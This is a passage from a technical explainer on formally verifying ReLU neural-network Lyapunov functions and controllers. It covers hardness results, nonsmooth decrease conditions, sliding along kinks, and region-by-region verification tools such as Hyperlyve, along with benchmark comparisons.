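If the conditions hold everywhere in a sublevel set except in the ball, every trajectory that starts in the set still reaches the ball in finite time, because V decreases outside the ball at a rate that stays above some positive number. The trajectory may leave the ball again, but V can then never exceed its largest value on the ball. In the pendulum example, a trajectory that enters a ball of radius 0.04 stays within about 0.065 of the origin from then on.

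The proof doesn't show that the state converges to the equilibrium. Inside the excluded ball, the state could settle at a slightly different point or cycle forever. A separate analysis near the equilibrium, for example with a quadratic Lyapunov function, can prove convergence. This analysis must cover the whole set in which trajectories can end up, which is larger than the ball.

Yarbrough and colleagues leave a hole of 10⁻⁶, smaller than the holes they report for other tools. FOSSIL, which finds polynomial Lyapunov functions, excludes a radius of about 10⁻⁴. LyZNet, which combines a quadratic Lyapunov function with a neural one, excludes about 10⁻². A 2025 method by Li and colleagues excludes about 0.1, but this figure uses a rescaled measure and is not directly comparable with the others.

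FOSSIL and LyZNet both use dReal, a solver that allows a small error in each inequality. If V decreases at the rate |x|², an allowed error of 10⁻⁸ is larger than the margin everywhere within 10⁻⁴ of the origin. Yarbrough and colleagues attribute their smaller hole to the constant gradient of a ReLU Lyapunov function within each region, which leaves only the dynamics to bound. The margin also shrinks more slowly near the origin, because a constant gradient makes V's rate of change roughly proportional to |x|. At a distance of 10⁻⁶, the margin is around 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻¹² for a smooth V.

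A pendulum that settles 10⁻⁴ radians from upright is good enough for most purposes. But a check that excludes a region of that size around upright could miss a real defect in a model, such as the shifted equilibrium in Robinson and colleagues' learned pendulum.

### How hard is the check in the worst case?

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that the problem is in the class NP, where a proposed solution is quick to check, and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. Every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of making a logical formula true when each of its clauses has a form like "p or q or not r".

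Yarbrough and colleagues claim similar results for ReLU Lyapunov functions. They state that checking positivity and checking the decrease condition are both co-NP-complete, the latter even when V is known to be positive. Both proofs have gaps. In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly, which here is a single state that violates the condition and so refutes the certificate.

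For positivity, the hardness argument relies on a 1987 paper by Murty and Kabadi for the claim that finding a state with V ≤ 0 is NP-complete, but that paper is about quadratic and nonlinear programming, not ReLU networks. The argument also relies on the assumption that joining this problem to another with "or" leaves it NP-complete, which is false in general. For example, suppose each formula is written in red or blue ink. One problem accepts every red formula and the satisfiable blue ones, and another accepts every blue formula and the satisfiable red ones. Each problem is NP-complete, but every formula is accepted by at least one, so the answer to the combined problem is always yes.

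A direct construction shows that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is indeed hard. Take any 3-SAT formula. Use one state variable xᵢ for each logical variable and an extra one, s, and let every state variable decay at a rate equal to its own value. The domain is the set where 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ s ≤ 1, with xᵢ = s standing for "true" and xᵢ = 0 for "false". Let V be the sum of these terms:

- for each variable, xᵢ − max(0, 2xᵢ − s), which is zero only if xᵢ is 0 or s
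- for each clause, a neuron that is zero when the clause is true, such as max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂) for "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃".

V is never negative, and away from the origin it is zero exactly at the states that represent a satisfying assignment. No term contains a constant, so V scales in proportion to the state and changes at the rate −V along every trajectory. Positivity and decrease therefore hold or fail together, and V is a Lyapunov function exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. A fast method for checking V would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The closed loop is very simple, so all the difficulty comes from the regions of V, even though V has only one hidden layer.

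For the decrease condition, Yarbrough and colleagues start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a quadratic function is ever non-negative on a polytope. They choose a V whose gradient on the polytope is (1, …, 1) and dynamics whose components add up to the quadratic function, so V changes at a rate equal to that function. But they don't show that the dynamics are zero at the origin, that V is positive, or that V decreases in its other regions. The decrease condition could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the quadratic function.

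This proof can be repaired too. Let the domain be the box where all n state variables lie between 0 and 1, and let V be their sum. The dynamics

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵀMx/n + (xᵢ − average of all xⱼ)

make V change at the rate −xᵀMx. If the entries of M don't add up to zero, the origin is the only equilibrium. V never rises exactly when xᵀMx ≥ 0 for all non-negative x, and Murty and Kabadi did prove that deciding this is co-NP-complete.

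In this example V has only one linear region, so the hardness comes entirely from the nonlinear dynamics and the number of state variables. The same is true of the argument by Yarbrough and colleagues, which places all the difficulty inside a single region. As they note, listing the regions makes positivity easy to check, because we then only need to evaluate V at the corners. Listing them doesn't make the decrease condition easy to check if the dynamics are nonlinear.

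Listing the regions can itself be hard. Yarbrough and colleagues cite a proof that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

### What the worst case leaves open

The 3-SAT construction needs one state variable for every logical variable, so the hard cases have many inputs. A pendulum has two state variables however large its controller is. Ferlez and Shoukry proved in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that, for a network with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Their method visits every region formed by the neurons' boundaries and solves linear programs in each. The number of linear programs needed to visit the regions grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power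 d + 1, where d is the number of inputs. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies that number by about 8 for a pendulum and by about 8,000 for a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which take the minimum of affine functions within each of several groups and then the maximum of those minima. Any ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, but a deep network can become exponentially larger. Their theorems concern whether a network's output stays within given limits, not the decrease condition, though they adapt the method to check that a linear system with a neural controller stays inside a chosen set.

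Deciding whether a closed loop is stable is even harder than checking a given certificate. Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved in 2001 that no algorithm can decide global stability for every discrete-time system of the form x_next = clip(Ax), where "clip" limits each entry to between −1 and 1. Each clip is the difference of two ReLUs minus a constant, so these systems are ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Blondel and his coauthors proved the same for continuous piecewise affine systems with three state variables.

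Despite these results, a given V can be checked. If V is a ReLU network and the closed loop is piecewise affine, a bounded domain contains finitely many combinations of regions, so the check always finishes. But no program can take every such system and either find a Lyapunov function or correctly report that the system is unstable.

Worst-case results are also a poor guide to trained networks. The hard examples have weights chosen to encode a logical formula, and nobody has shown that training tends to produce similar weights. Yarbrough and colleagues counted the regions of two reinforcement-learning networks with eight inputs. One, for a lunar-landing task, has 128 neurons and only 734 regions in its domain, although a single layer of that size could produce about 1.5 × 10¹² regions. The other, for an aircraft task, has 512 neurons and about 6.4 million regions.

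How long a check takes depends on more than the number of regions. Yarbrough and colleagues verified a Lyapunov function with 10,868 regions in 11.7 seconds for the Lorenz system, a three-variable model with simple polynomial dynamics. Verifying a function with 3,010 regions for a two-joint robot arm took 143 seconds. The arm has four state variables, more complicated dynamics and a neural controller, all of which make the function's rate of change harder to bound within each region.

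## What changes when the Lyapunov function itself has kinks?

A ReLU network used as the Lyapunov function V has a constant gradient inside each linear region but no gradient on the boundaries, where its slope jumps. The continuous-time decrease condition, ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, is therefore undefined there. If the closed loop is continuous and V decreases by a definite margin inside the regions, checking the interiors is enough to show that V also decreases on the boundaries. If the closed loop is discontinuous, V can decrease on both sides of a boundary and still increase along it.

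### Two substitutes for the gradient

Take V(x) = |x| + max(0, x − 1) on a line. At x = 1 its slope jumps from 1 to 2. The upper Dini derivative measures how fast V changes in the direction the state is moving:

D⁺V(x) = lim sup [V(x + δf(x)) − V(x)] / δ as δ shrinks to 0 from above.

If the state at x = 1 moves left at speed 1, only the left-hand slope counts and V falls at rate 1, whereas if it moves right at the same speed, V rises at rate 2. For a ReLU network, the quotient stops changing once δ is small enough, so the Dini derivative is the velocity multiplied by V's gradient in the region the state is moving into.

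The Clarke gradient is a single set used for every direction of motion. It contains every limit of gradients at nearby states and all weighted averages of those limits. The decrease condition requires v·f(x) < 0 for every v in this set, which is at least as strict as the Dini condition. At x = 1 the set is the interval from 1 to 2, so v·f(x) ranges from −2 to −1 for the state moving left.

Software often avoids the question by assigning ReLU a fixed slope at zero, usually 0. This can give a wrong answer. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but this convention gives a slope of 0 at x = 0. Setting ReLU's slope at zero to 1 instead gives 2. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier verifiers for relying on such a convention. Those verifiers check barrier certificates,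 which are functions that prove a system never leaves a safe set, but they apply a theorem that holds only for functions without kinks.

### Small errors in value, large errors in slope

A network can match a good Lyapunov function closely in value and still have the wrong slope. Suppose that dx/dt = −x and that a network has learned V = x² plus a triangular ripple that swings between −0.001 and 0.001 with a period of 0.01. The ripple rises or falls by 0.002 over each distance of 0.005, so its slope alternates between 0.4 and −0.4. Between x = 0 and x = 0.2, V therefore increases along trajectories on half of the ripple's linear pieces, although it never differs from x² by more than 0.001.

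Careful interpolation keeps the errors in both value and slope small. In *Representation of practical nonsmooth control Lyapunov functions by piecewise affine functions*, Grüne, Sperl and Chatterjee consider a smooth function and the piecewise affine function that agrees with it at the corners of a grid of triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. The error in value is at most a constant times Δ², and the error in slope is at most a constant times Δ, where Δ is the largest diameter of a triangle. For example, interpolating x² at points 0.1 apart gives errors of up to 0.0025 in value and 0.1 in slope. Placing the points 0.01 apart reduces the value error a hundredfold but the slope error only tenfold.

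The constants also depend on the shape of the triangles. Take the function x₁² on the thin triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0.05, 0.001). The affine function that matches it at the three corners is never off by more than 0.0025 in value, but its slope in the x₂ direction is −2.5, where the true slope is zero. Thin regions are a particular risk in V because a small error in value across a narrow width produces a steep slope.

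### Checking the interiors is enough for continuous dynamics

The boundaries between a ReLU network's linear regions have no volume, but a trajectory can run along one, so a proof has to cover them. *Piecewise structure of Lyapunov functions and densely checked decrease conditions* (Della Rossa, Goebel and colleagues, 2020) gives a short argument for continuous dynamics. Suppose that V falls at a rate of at least ρ(x) wherever its gradient exists, where ρ is continuous and positive away from the equilibrium. As x approaches a boundary state through one of the regions that touch it, the velocity at x converges to the velocity at the boundary state, so the bound still holds there for that region's gradient. The same is true for every region that touches the state, so the bound also holds for every weighted average of their gradients, which is the Clarke condition. The argument works in any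 number of dimensions.

Yarbrough and colleagues base their verifier on a similar theorem, which they prove without assuming a margin. They assume that V's rate of change is strictly negative in the interior of every region, and that the dynamics are continuously differentiable with a single equilibrium. A strictly negative rate can still approach zero near a boundary, so this only shows that V does not rise on the boundary itself. That would allow a trajectory to circle along boundaries forever with V constant. They rule this out by arguing that such a cycle would need corners, which trajectories of smooth dynamics cannot have.

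In the plane, this last step is correct and needs only continuity. The boundaries are straight segments, so a cycle would have to turn at a corner. A continuous velocity that points along both segments at a corner must be zero there, so the corner would be a second equilibrium.

The step fails in three dimensions, where boundaries are flat faces and a smooth circle fits inside a face. For a counterexample, let s be the largest of |x₁|, |x₂| and |x₃|, and let

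V = s + max(0, s − 2).

This is a ReLU network, and one of its boundaries is the surface of the cube s = 2. The circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 at height x₃ = 2 lies in the cube's top face. Near the circle, let the velocity be

(−x₂, x₁, −(x₁² + x₂² − 1)² − (x₃ − 2)²),

and blend it smoothly into −x further away, so that the origin is the only equilibrium. Above and below the top face, x₃ falls and V falls with it. On the circle itself the third component is zero, and the state goes round forever with V = 2. Every assumption of the theorem holds, but the closed loop is not asymptotically stable on the whole domain. Adding state variables that decay to zero gives the same failure in four or more dimensions, and smoother dynamics do not help.

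The theorem can be repaired by requiring the maximum of V's rate of change to be strictly negative on each region, including its boundary, except in the excluded ball around the equilibrium. This supplies the margin that Della Rossa and colleagues' argument needs. It also matches how a verifier based on guaranteed bounds works. On the two regions that meet at the circle, any sound upper bound on V's rate of change would be at least zero, so the verifier would not accept the certificate. The gap in the theorem as stated therefore does not by itself mean that the certificates the program accepts are wrong.

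Proving only that trajectories never leave a set requires no margin. Ren and colleagues show this for barrier certificates, whose safe set is where a ReLU network h is at least zero. If the dynamics are locally Lipschitz, meaning they have no infinitely steep parts, the set is invariant exactly when w·f(x) ≥ 0 on its boundary in each relevant linear region, where w is the gradient of h there. This condition allows a state to circle on the boundary, since it stays in the set. The same test applies to a sublevel set V ≤ c by taking h = c − V.

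An earlier exact test by Zhang and colleagues also examined every combination of regions that meet. Ten regions that share a point have 1,023 such combinations, but Ren and colleagues' test needs fewer than ten checks there. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on 24 networks, their test verified or refuted every certificate, while the earlier test verified five.

Kinks can also help combine barrier certificates. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (Samanipour and Poonawala, 2026) takes the maximum of several piecewise affine barrier functions to certify the union of their safe sets. Where two of the functions tie, the Clarke gradient of the maximum consists of the weighted averages of their Clarke gradients.

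The interior check relies on V having finitely many pieces. For the unstable system dx/dt = x, Della Rossa and colleagues construct a function V whose slope is 1 on some parts of the line and −1 on others, with some of both in every interval, however short. The parts with slope 1 make up more than half of every interval that starts at zero, so V is positive away from the origin and grows without limit. There are states arbitrarily close to every state where V decreases, but all trajectories except the one at rest go to infinity. A ReLU network can't behave like this because its slope is constant throughout each region.

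### Sliding along a kink

The limit argument breaks down if the velocity jumps. Suppose that in some part of the state space V = x₂ + 2|x₁| and the velocity is (−sign x₁, 1). On both sides of the line x₁ = 0, V changes at the rate 1 − 2 = −1, and the velocity carries the state towards the line. Once there, the state cannot leave the line and slides along it with velocity (0, 1). V then rises at the rate 1, although it falls everywhere else.

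Filippov's standard definition of motion on such a line allows every weighted average of the velocities on the two sides. Here these averages are the velocities (a, 1) with a between −1 and 1, and only a = 0 keeps the state on the line. This sliding velocity, (0, 1), is not the limit of the velocity from either side, so the interior checks don't cover it.

A ReLU controller is continuous, so it does not cause this problem in a machine whose own dynamics are continuous. Dry friction can cause it, and so can a controller that switches between a few fixed commands. A very steep controller nearly reproduces the problem. If sign x₁ is replaced by clip(x₁/ε), which a ReLU network can compute exactly, the closed loop is continuous, but V rises where |x₁| < ε/2. An interior check would find the violation, but with ε = 10⁻⁶ it lies in a strip only 10⁻⁶ wide. A program that skipped this strip as too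 thin would miss a serious failure. The earlier estimate that V changes little across a skipped strip applies only if the state crosses the strip, and here the state stays inside and travels along it.

For discontinuous dynamics, the Clarke condition is safe but can be too strict. If we change the velocity in the example to (−sign x₁, −1), the state still slides along the line, but V now falls at rate 1. The Clarke condition tests every allowed velocity (a, −1) against every gradient (g, 1) with g between −2 and 2. Their dot product, ag − 1, reaches +1, so the condition rejects V even though V decreases.

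*Nonpathological ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Interconnected Differential Inclusions* (2021) proves that for functions made of smooth pieces, including ReLU networks, all Clarke gradients give the same rate of change at almost every moment along any trajectory. A verifier can therefore use a finer test that ignores velocities for which the gradients give different rates. In the example this leaves only a = 0, where V falls at rate 1, so the test accepts the certificate. In the original example it leaves the same sliding motion, where V rises, so the test correctly rejects the certificate.

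### The corner at the equilibrium

The equilibrium has to be a corner of V's linear regions. If it lay inside a region, V would be affine around it. An affine function that is zero at a point is either negative on one side of that point or zero all around it, and both violate the Lyapunov conditions. If the equilibrium lay on a boundary but not at a corner, the same would be true along the boundary.

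Near its corner at the equilibrium, a piecewise affine V grows in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium, whereas a quadratic function grows with the square of that distance. V therefore can't be quadratic there, however many regions it has. In the plane, its small sublevel sets are scaled copies of one polygon rather than ellipses, and each side of the polygon belongs to one linear piece.

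How many sides the polygon needs depends on how strongly the closed loop is damped. Many controlled machines spiral towards the equilibrium. In suitable coordinates, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks at a relative rate σ while the state turns at an angular speed ω. At the point of a side nearest the origin, the motion is inward. Towards one end of the side, the turning carries the state outwards, and this outweighs the shrinking once the angle from the nearest point exceeds arctan(σ/ω). A polygon on which V falls everywhere therefore needs more than

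π / arctan(σ/ω)

sides, and a regular polygon achieves the smallest possible number.

The linear closed loop of the worked example has σ = 0.5 and ω ≈ 0.87, so V needs at least seven pieces. The hanging pendulum that Robinson and colleagues modelled has much weaker damping, with σ = 0.05 and ω ≈ 1.4. A piecewise affine V for it needs at least 88 pieces that meet at the equilibrium, whereas a quadratic function needs only one. A network with one hidden layer of 44 neurons can produce these pieces, but only if all 44 boundaries pass exactly through the equilibrium. Some thin regions in a ReLU certificate are therefore needed for the proof, not left over from training.

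### Continuous time and discrete time

In continuous time, a verifier has to bound the Lyapunov function's gradient, which jumps at the boundaries between regions. Working on one region at a time avoids the jumps. If the verifier instead works on boxes of states that contain a boundary, the range of possible slopes does not shrink as the boxes get smaller.

The function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) shows how this can block a proof. On any box that contains x = 0, each of the function's two neurons can be on or off, so a program that bounds their slopes separately finds a total slope between 0 and 2. If the state moves left at speed 1, the function falls at rate 1, but the program can only show that the function's rate of change is between −2 and 0. Splitting the box again does not help, because one of the parts still contains x = 0. The program has to check the neurons' on and off cases instead.

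The discrete-time condition needs no gradient, and the range of V on a box shrinks with the box, even if the box contains a kink. The condition is also less sensitive to ripples. For x_next = 0.9x and V = x², V falls by 0.19x² at each step, and the ripple from the earlier example can change this difference by at most 0.002, so V is guaranteed to decrease wherever |x| > 0.103. If the ripple's height and period are both ten times smaller, its slope is still 0.4, so in continuous time V still rises on half of the pieces up to x = 0.2. In discrete time, V is then guaranteed to decrease wherever |x| > 0.033.

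This advantage disappears as the time step gets shorter. With x_next = 0.99x, the state moves only 1% of the way to the origin in each step, so V drops only slightly and the ripple's slope matters again. The original ripple then allows a guarantee only beyond about |x| = 0.2, as in continuous time.

Short steps also require small boxes. Suppose a verifier separately computes an upper bound on V at the next state and a lower bound on V at the current state. For V = x² near x = 1, it can prove that V decreases on boxes up to about 0.11 wide when x_next = 0.9x, but only about 0.01 wide when x_next = 0.99x. Larger boxes can work if the bounds account for how both values depend on the same state.

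### Do ReLU Lyapunov functions exist?

For a fixed controller, the Lyapunov function V usually doesn't need kinks. Della Rossa and colleagues note that, under some conditions on the dynamics, an asymptotically stable system always has a smooth Lyapunov function. The situation is different when engineers look for V before they have a controller, since they then need a control Lyapunov function, for which at least one available command makes V decrease at every state other than the equilibrium.

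Some systems have a control Lyapunov function but no smooth one. Grüne and colleagues use a standard example called Artstein's circles:

dx₁/dt = (x₂² − x₁²)u, dx₂/dt = −2x₁x₂u, with u between −1 and 1.

Apart from those on the horizontal axis, the state moves on a circle through the origin, and the command only decides the direction and speed. V is zero at the origin and positive on the rest of the circle, so it has a highest point somewhere on it. If V had a gradient there, its slope along the circle would be zero, and no command could make it fall. A function that works is

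V = √(4x₁² + 3x₂²) − |x₁|,

which has a kink along the vertical axis. At (0, 1), full command in either direction makes V fall at the rate 1. A ReLU controller could not stabilize this system, however. It would have to command opposite directions on the two sides of each circle, so, being continuous, it would give zero somewhere in between and the state would stop there.

The kink in this function is concave, like the ridge of a roof. At a concave kink, a command that makes V fall according to any one of the adjoining pieces also makes V fall at the kink. At a convex kink, like the bottom of a valley, a single command must make V fall according to every piece the state could move into. The sliding example had a convex kink at x₁ = 0. A command of −1 on the right and +1 on the left made V fall, but at the kink no command from −1 to +1 did.

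Grüne and colleagues prove that piecewise affine control Lyapunov functions exist for some systems. Their main assumption is that, outside a ball of radius ε around the equilibrium, the system has a control Lyapunov function that is the minimum of finitely many smooth functions. On any bounded region of that function's domain, some piecewise affine function then satisfies the control Lyapunov conditions outside the ball. If the assumption holds for every ε, the ball can be as small as desired. They know of no theorem that gives conditions for such a finite minimum to exist, but every example they found in the literature appears to have one.

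The ball is needed because of the vanishing margin described earlier. The result guarantees only that the state can be steered into a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and this neighbourhood shrinks to nothing as the ball does. Some systems need no ball. For example, the seven-piece function for the worked example decreases all the way to the origin.

The same assumption guarantees that a ReLU network with at most ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ + 1 layers exists for n state variables. The bound is three layers for a pendulum with two state variables and five for a quadrotor with 12. The theorem does not limit the number of neurons in each layer, so the network could have a very large number of linear regions.

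It also gives no way to find the network. Grüne and colleagues think its practical relevance may be limited, because an ordinary ReLU network can have convex kinks, which need extra conditions and training samples on the boundaries. So they also propose taking the minimum of several smooth networks, which has only concave kinks. For Artstein's circles, they trained two networks, each with 32 smooth neurons, on the two halves of the known formula and joined them with four ReLU neurons. This confirms that such a network can represent a valid function outside a small ball, but the training data came from a solution they already had.

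## Can the conditions be checked one region at a time?

A ReLU Lyapunov function V is affine on each of its linear regions, so once a program has listed the regions, the proof splits into a finite number of small problems. Current tools can list millions of regions in minutes. On a two-joint robot arm, this approach took under three minutes, while two general verifiers reached a one-hour limit. However, it needs more computation as the number of regions grows, very thin regions can leave gaps in the list, and the tools that handle exact nonlinear dynamics have only been tried with smooth controllers.

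### Walking from region to region

A program can list the regions by starting in one of them and crossing its sides. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, do this in four steps:

1. Choose a state inside a region and evaluate the network there to find the activation pattern.
2. Write the region as a set of inequalities and remove the redundant ones. Each remaining inequality describes a facet, which in two dimensions is a side of a polygon.
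3. For each facet, work out the activation pattern on the other side.
4. Add every new pattern to a list of regions to visit, and repeat until the list is empty.

A search of the three-neuron controller from the first section can start at (0.1, 0.1), where the pattern is (on, on, off). This region is a triangle, and crossing its three sides gives (off, on, off), (on, off, off) and (on, on, on). Crossing the sides of those regions gives the last three: (off, off, off), (off, on, on) and (on, off, on). The region where all the neurons are off has only two sides, because the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 does not touch it. The search therefore never tests the impossible pattern (off, off, on).

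The list is complete because a chain of shared facets connects any two regions. An algorithm can find a region's facets by solving one linear program per neuron, which tests whether the other inequalities already imply that neuron's inequality. The work is roughly proportional to the number of regions times the number of neurons, and the algorithm doesn't have to go through all 2ᵐ patterns of m neurons.

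Several neurons can share a boundary. In |x₁| = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁), both neurons switch at x₁ = 0, so a search that crosses that line must flip both. Flipping only one gives an activation pattern that matches no region, and the search stops there. Degenerate arrangements are common in Lyapunov functions because many boundaries meet at the equilibrium. Yarbrough and colleagues report that RPM gave incorrect results on two Lyapunov networks for this reason.

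### Two linear programs per region

The check is simplest when the closed loop is piecewise affine too. In *Stability analysis and controller synthesis using single-hidden-layer ReLU neural networks*, Samanipour and Poonawala represent both the closed loop and V as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The two networks generally have different regions, so they add each network's neurons to the other with output weights of zero. This changes neither function, but both are now affine on every region of the common subdivision.

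In a region where V and the dynamics are both affine, V = pᵀx + q and dx/dt = Ax + a, so V changes at the rate pᵀ(Ax + a), which is also affine. One linear program finds the smallest value of V in the region, and another finds its largest rate of change. Both answers are exact, apart from rounding. The S-procedure used for piecewise quadratic functions, however, can miss a valid V.

Samanipour and Poonawala also use the regions to search for V. They fix its hidden neurons, which fixes the regions, and look for output weights that satisfy the conditions. Farkas' lemma replaces the requirement that an inequality hold at every state in a region with the equivalent requirement that certain non-negative multipliers exist. The search is then a convex optimization problem that minimizes the total violation. If some violation remains, the algorithm adds neurons whose boundaries are meant to cut the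 violating regions and solves the problem again.

A new neuron's boundary extends across the whole state space, so it also cuts regions that had no violation. Samanipour and Poonawala cannot guarantee that a new neuron helps, and the algorithm may never stop. On a frictionless oscillator, it would add neurons forever. This agrees with the formula in the previous section, where the number of pieces V needs grows without limit as the damping goes to zero.

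Their five examples contain a few hundred regions each:

| Closed loop | Neurons | Regions | Time to list regions (s) | Time to find V (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state system with a predictive controller | 347 | 356 | 27.0 | 75.2 |
| Vehicle following a path | 134 | 492 | 3.9 | 17.8 |
| Mass on a spring with a limited force | 64 | 926 | 2.2 | 29.9 |
| Four-state system | 26 | 160 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
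| Pendulum with a limited torque | 216 | 904 | 11.4 | 208.1 |

In the pendulum example, the algorithm also designed the controller, and the result proves stability but not convergence. The vehicle and pendulum results apply to ReLU approximations of the dynamics, with 50 and 20 neurons respectively, not to the original equations.

Samanipour and Poonawala say their method can handle hundreds of regions but not thousands. The number of neurons also matters because each region adds about two unknowns per neuron to the optimization problem. By their formula, the first example has about 248,000 unknowns, while the spring example has about 121,000 despite having more than twice as many regions.

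### Regions or network size?

A large network can have few regions, so its size alone doesn't reliably predict how long listing them will take. García Soto and Prabhakar (2025) tested this on randomly generated networks in *A Compositional Algorithm for Computing a Switched System Representation*. Their algorithm lists the regions of each layer separately and then combines the layers. To combine two layers, it finds the states that pass from the first region into the second for every pair of regions, one from each layer.

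They conclude that run time depends on the number of regions and not on the size of the network. Of two networks with five layers of at most seven neurons, one had 10 regions and took 0.5 seconds, while the other had 12,787 regions and took 138 seconds. But run time only roughly tracks the number of regions. A four-layer network with 205 regions took 12.3 seconds, about two-thirds as long as a five-layer network with 6,519. The algorithm also spends time testing pairs that turn out to be empty, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Crossing facets avoids many of these tests because it tries only neighbouring regions.

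García Soto and Prabhakar then used the list of regions to prove that a small discrete-time system with a ReLU controller is stable. The controller has eight regions, and in each one the closed-loop matrix shrinks every vector, so the distance from the origin is a Lyapunov function. This is an easy case because the system would also be stable with the controller switched off.

### Nonlinear dynamics and sampling

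When the dynamics are nonlinear, V's rate of change in a region is w·f(x), where w is the constant gradient of V there. This rate is no longer affine in x, so a linear program can't find its maximum.

The first version of Hyperlyve, which Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues published in May 2026, handles V with one hidden layer. It lists the regions and uses a global optimizer called SHGO to look for V's largest rate of change in each. SHGO samples the region and starts local searches from promising samples, but it is certain to find the maximum only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Any violation it finds is real, since anyone can evaluate the rate of change at that state, but finding none does not prove that none exists. The paper nevertheless describes the method as sound and complete.

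Hyperlyve's largest test used two coupled oscillators with four state variables in total. For an 80-neuron V with 876,655 regions, Hyperlyve found no violation in 1,519 seconds. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that computes guaranteed bounds over boxes of states, reached no result within two hours. Hyperlyve was searching for violations while α,β-CROWN was attempting a proof, so these times don't show that Hyperlyve proves the same thing faster.

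For an invalid 50-neuron V, Hyperlyve found three violations in 390 seconds, while α,β-CROWN ran for two hours and explored 136 million subproblems in one part of the domain without finding any. On an 80-neuron function with violations in hundreds of regions, the two programs took 1,426 and 1,458 seconds.

### The layer tree

The November 2026 version of Hyperlyve handles deep networks and replaces sampling with guaranteed bounds. It uses the tree structure described earlier, in which every region of one layer lies inside exactly one region of the previous layer, called its parent. Within a parent, the next layer's boundaries are flat, so the program can search each parent as if the network had a single layer, with the parent's facets as the outer boundary.

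In the second section, adding a second-layer neuron to the three-neuron controller split five of its seven regions in two. Those seven first-layer regions are the parents. A processor working on one parent finds one or two regions inside it and needs no information about the other six parents. Together, the seven searches find all twelve regions. No two processors visit the same region, so they don't need a shared list of visited regions.

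Whenever the search crosses a facet into a new pattern, a linear program finds the largest ball that fits inside the candidate region. If the ball is big enough, a geometry program called Qhull computes the region's facets and corners. Regions of the last layer go straight to the Lyapunov checks while the search continues elsewhere.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared the listing step with RPM and with Relucent, the tool from Gaines and Bi's work on region geometry. The table gives times in seconds for five of their eight networks.

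| Network | Inputs | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar-landing controller | 8 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Lyapunov function for the Lorenz system | 3 | 8,222 | wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 2 | 280,217 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 77.6 |
| Aircraft controller (Rejoin) | 8 | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940.2 |

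The last row works out to almost 6,800 regions per second, without any stability check. The paper's headline claim of a 150-fold speed-up matches the ACAS Xu comparison with Relucent. On the same network, Hyperlyve was 44 times as fast as RPM, but on the lunar-landing network RPM was slightly faster. The tests ran on a 64-core processor, and some of Hyperlyve's advantage comes from its being designed to use all the cores in parallel.

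### Corners for positivity, bounds for decrease

An affine function on a polytope takes its smallest value at a corner. Hyperlyve therefore proves that V is positive by evaluating it at the corners of every region. For V = |x₁| + |x₂| on the box from −1 to 1, the regions are four squares. Their corners are the origin, where V is 0, and eight other points, where V is 1 or 2. This proves that V is positive everywhere in the box except the origin.

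The number of corners rises quickly with dimension. The same function with ten state variables has 1,024 regions and 59,048 corners besides the origin. Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programming to find facets faster than Qhull as the dimension grows.

The decrease condition takes more work. Hyperlyve first runs a quick local search for a violation, starting from the centre of the region. If the search finds nothing, Hyperlyve draws a box around the region and computes an affine upper bound on V's rate of change that holds everywhere in the box. It then maximizes this bound over the region with a linear program. A negative maximum proves the decrease condition for the region. Otherwise, Hyperlyve halves the box and repeats the calculation on each half until it proves the condition on every part or finds a violation.

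Only the dynamics need bounds, because w is a known constant in each region. Checking the regions separately also covers their boundaries if V decreases by a definite margin (see the previous section). A negative upper bound guarantees that margin.

### Finding a Lyapunov function from scratch

Hyperlyve's developers ran the published benchmarks comparing it with other stability tools. In the first set, each tool had to find and verify a Lyapunov function V. For a pendulum with a neural controller, Hyperlyve's counterexample-guided loop took 11 seconds and produced V with 16 neurons and 37 regions. For the two-joint arm, it took 3,194 seconds and produced V with 42 neurons and 3,010 regions.

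On the pendulum, LyZNet took 318 seconds, the method of Li and colleagues took 595, and FOSSIL took 703. None of the three certified the arm. FOSSIL was faster on the smallest epidemic model, which has three state variables, taking 2.6 seconds compared with 7.0.

These times are hard to compare because the tools use different kinds and sizes of network. For the pendulum, FOSSIL used 5 neurons, LyZNet used 60, and Li and colleagues used 80. The times are also averages over successful runs only, so they exclude the time spent on failed runs.

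Yarbrough and colleagues also say that Hyperlyve typically certifies a much larger volume, because it covers the entire given domain while LyZNet and the method of Li and colleagues certify a region of attraction. But, as the first section showed, a trajectory can leave a box while V is falling. One of their test systems is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂,

on the box from −10 to 10. At the corner (10, 10), x₁ grows at the rate 90, so the state immediately leaves the box and enters a part of the state space that the program never checked. This system does converge from everywhere, but the certificate on the box doesn't prove it. The certificate guarantees convergence only from a sublevel set that fits inside the box, and this is the volume to compare with the other tools' regions of attraction.

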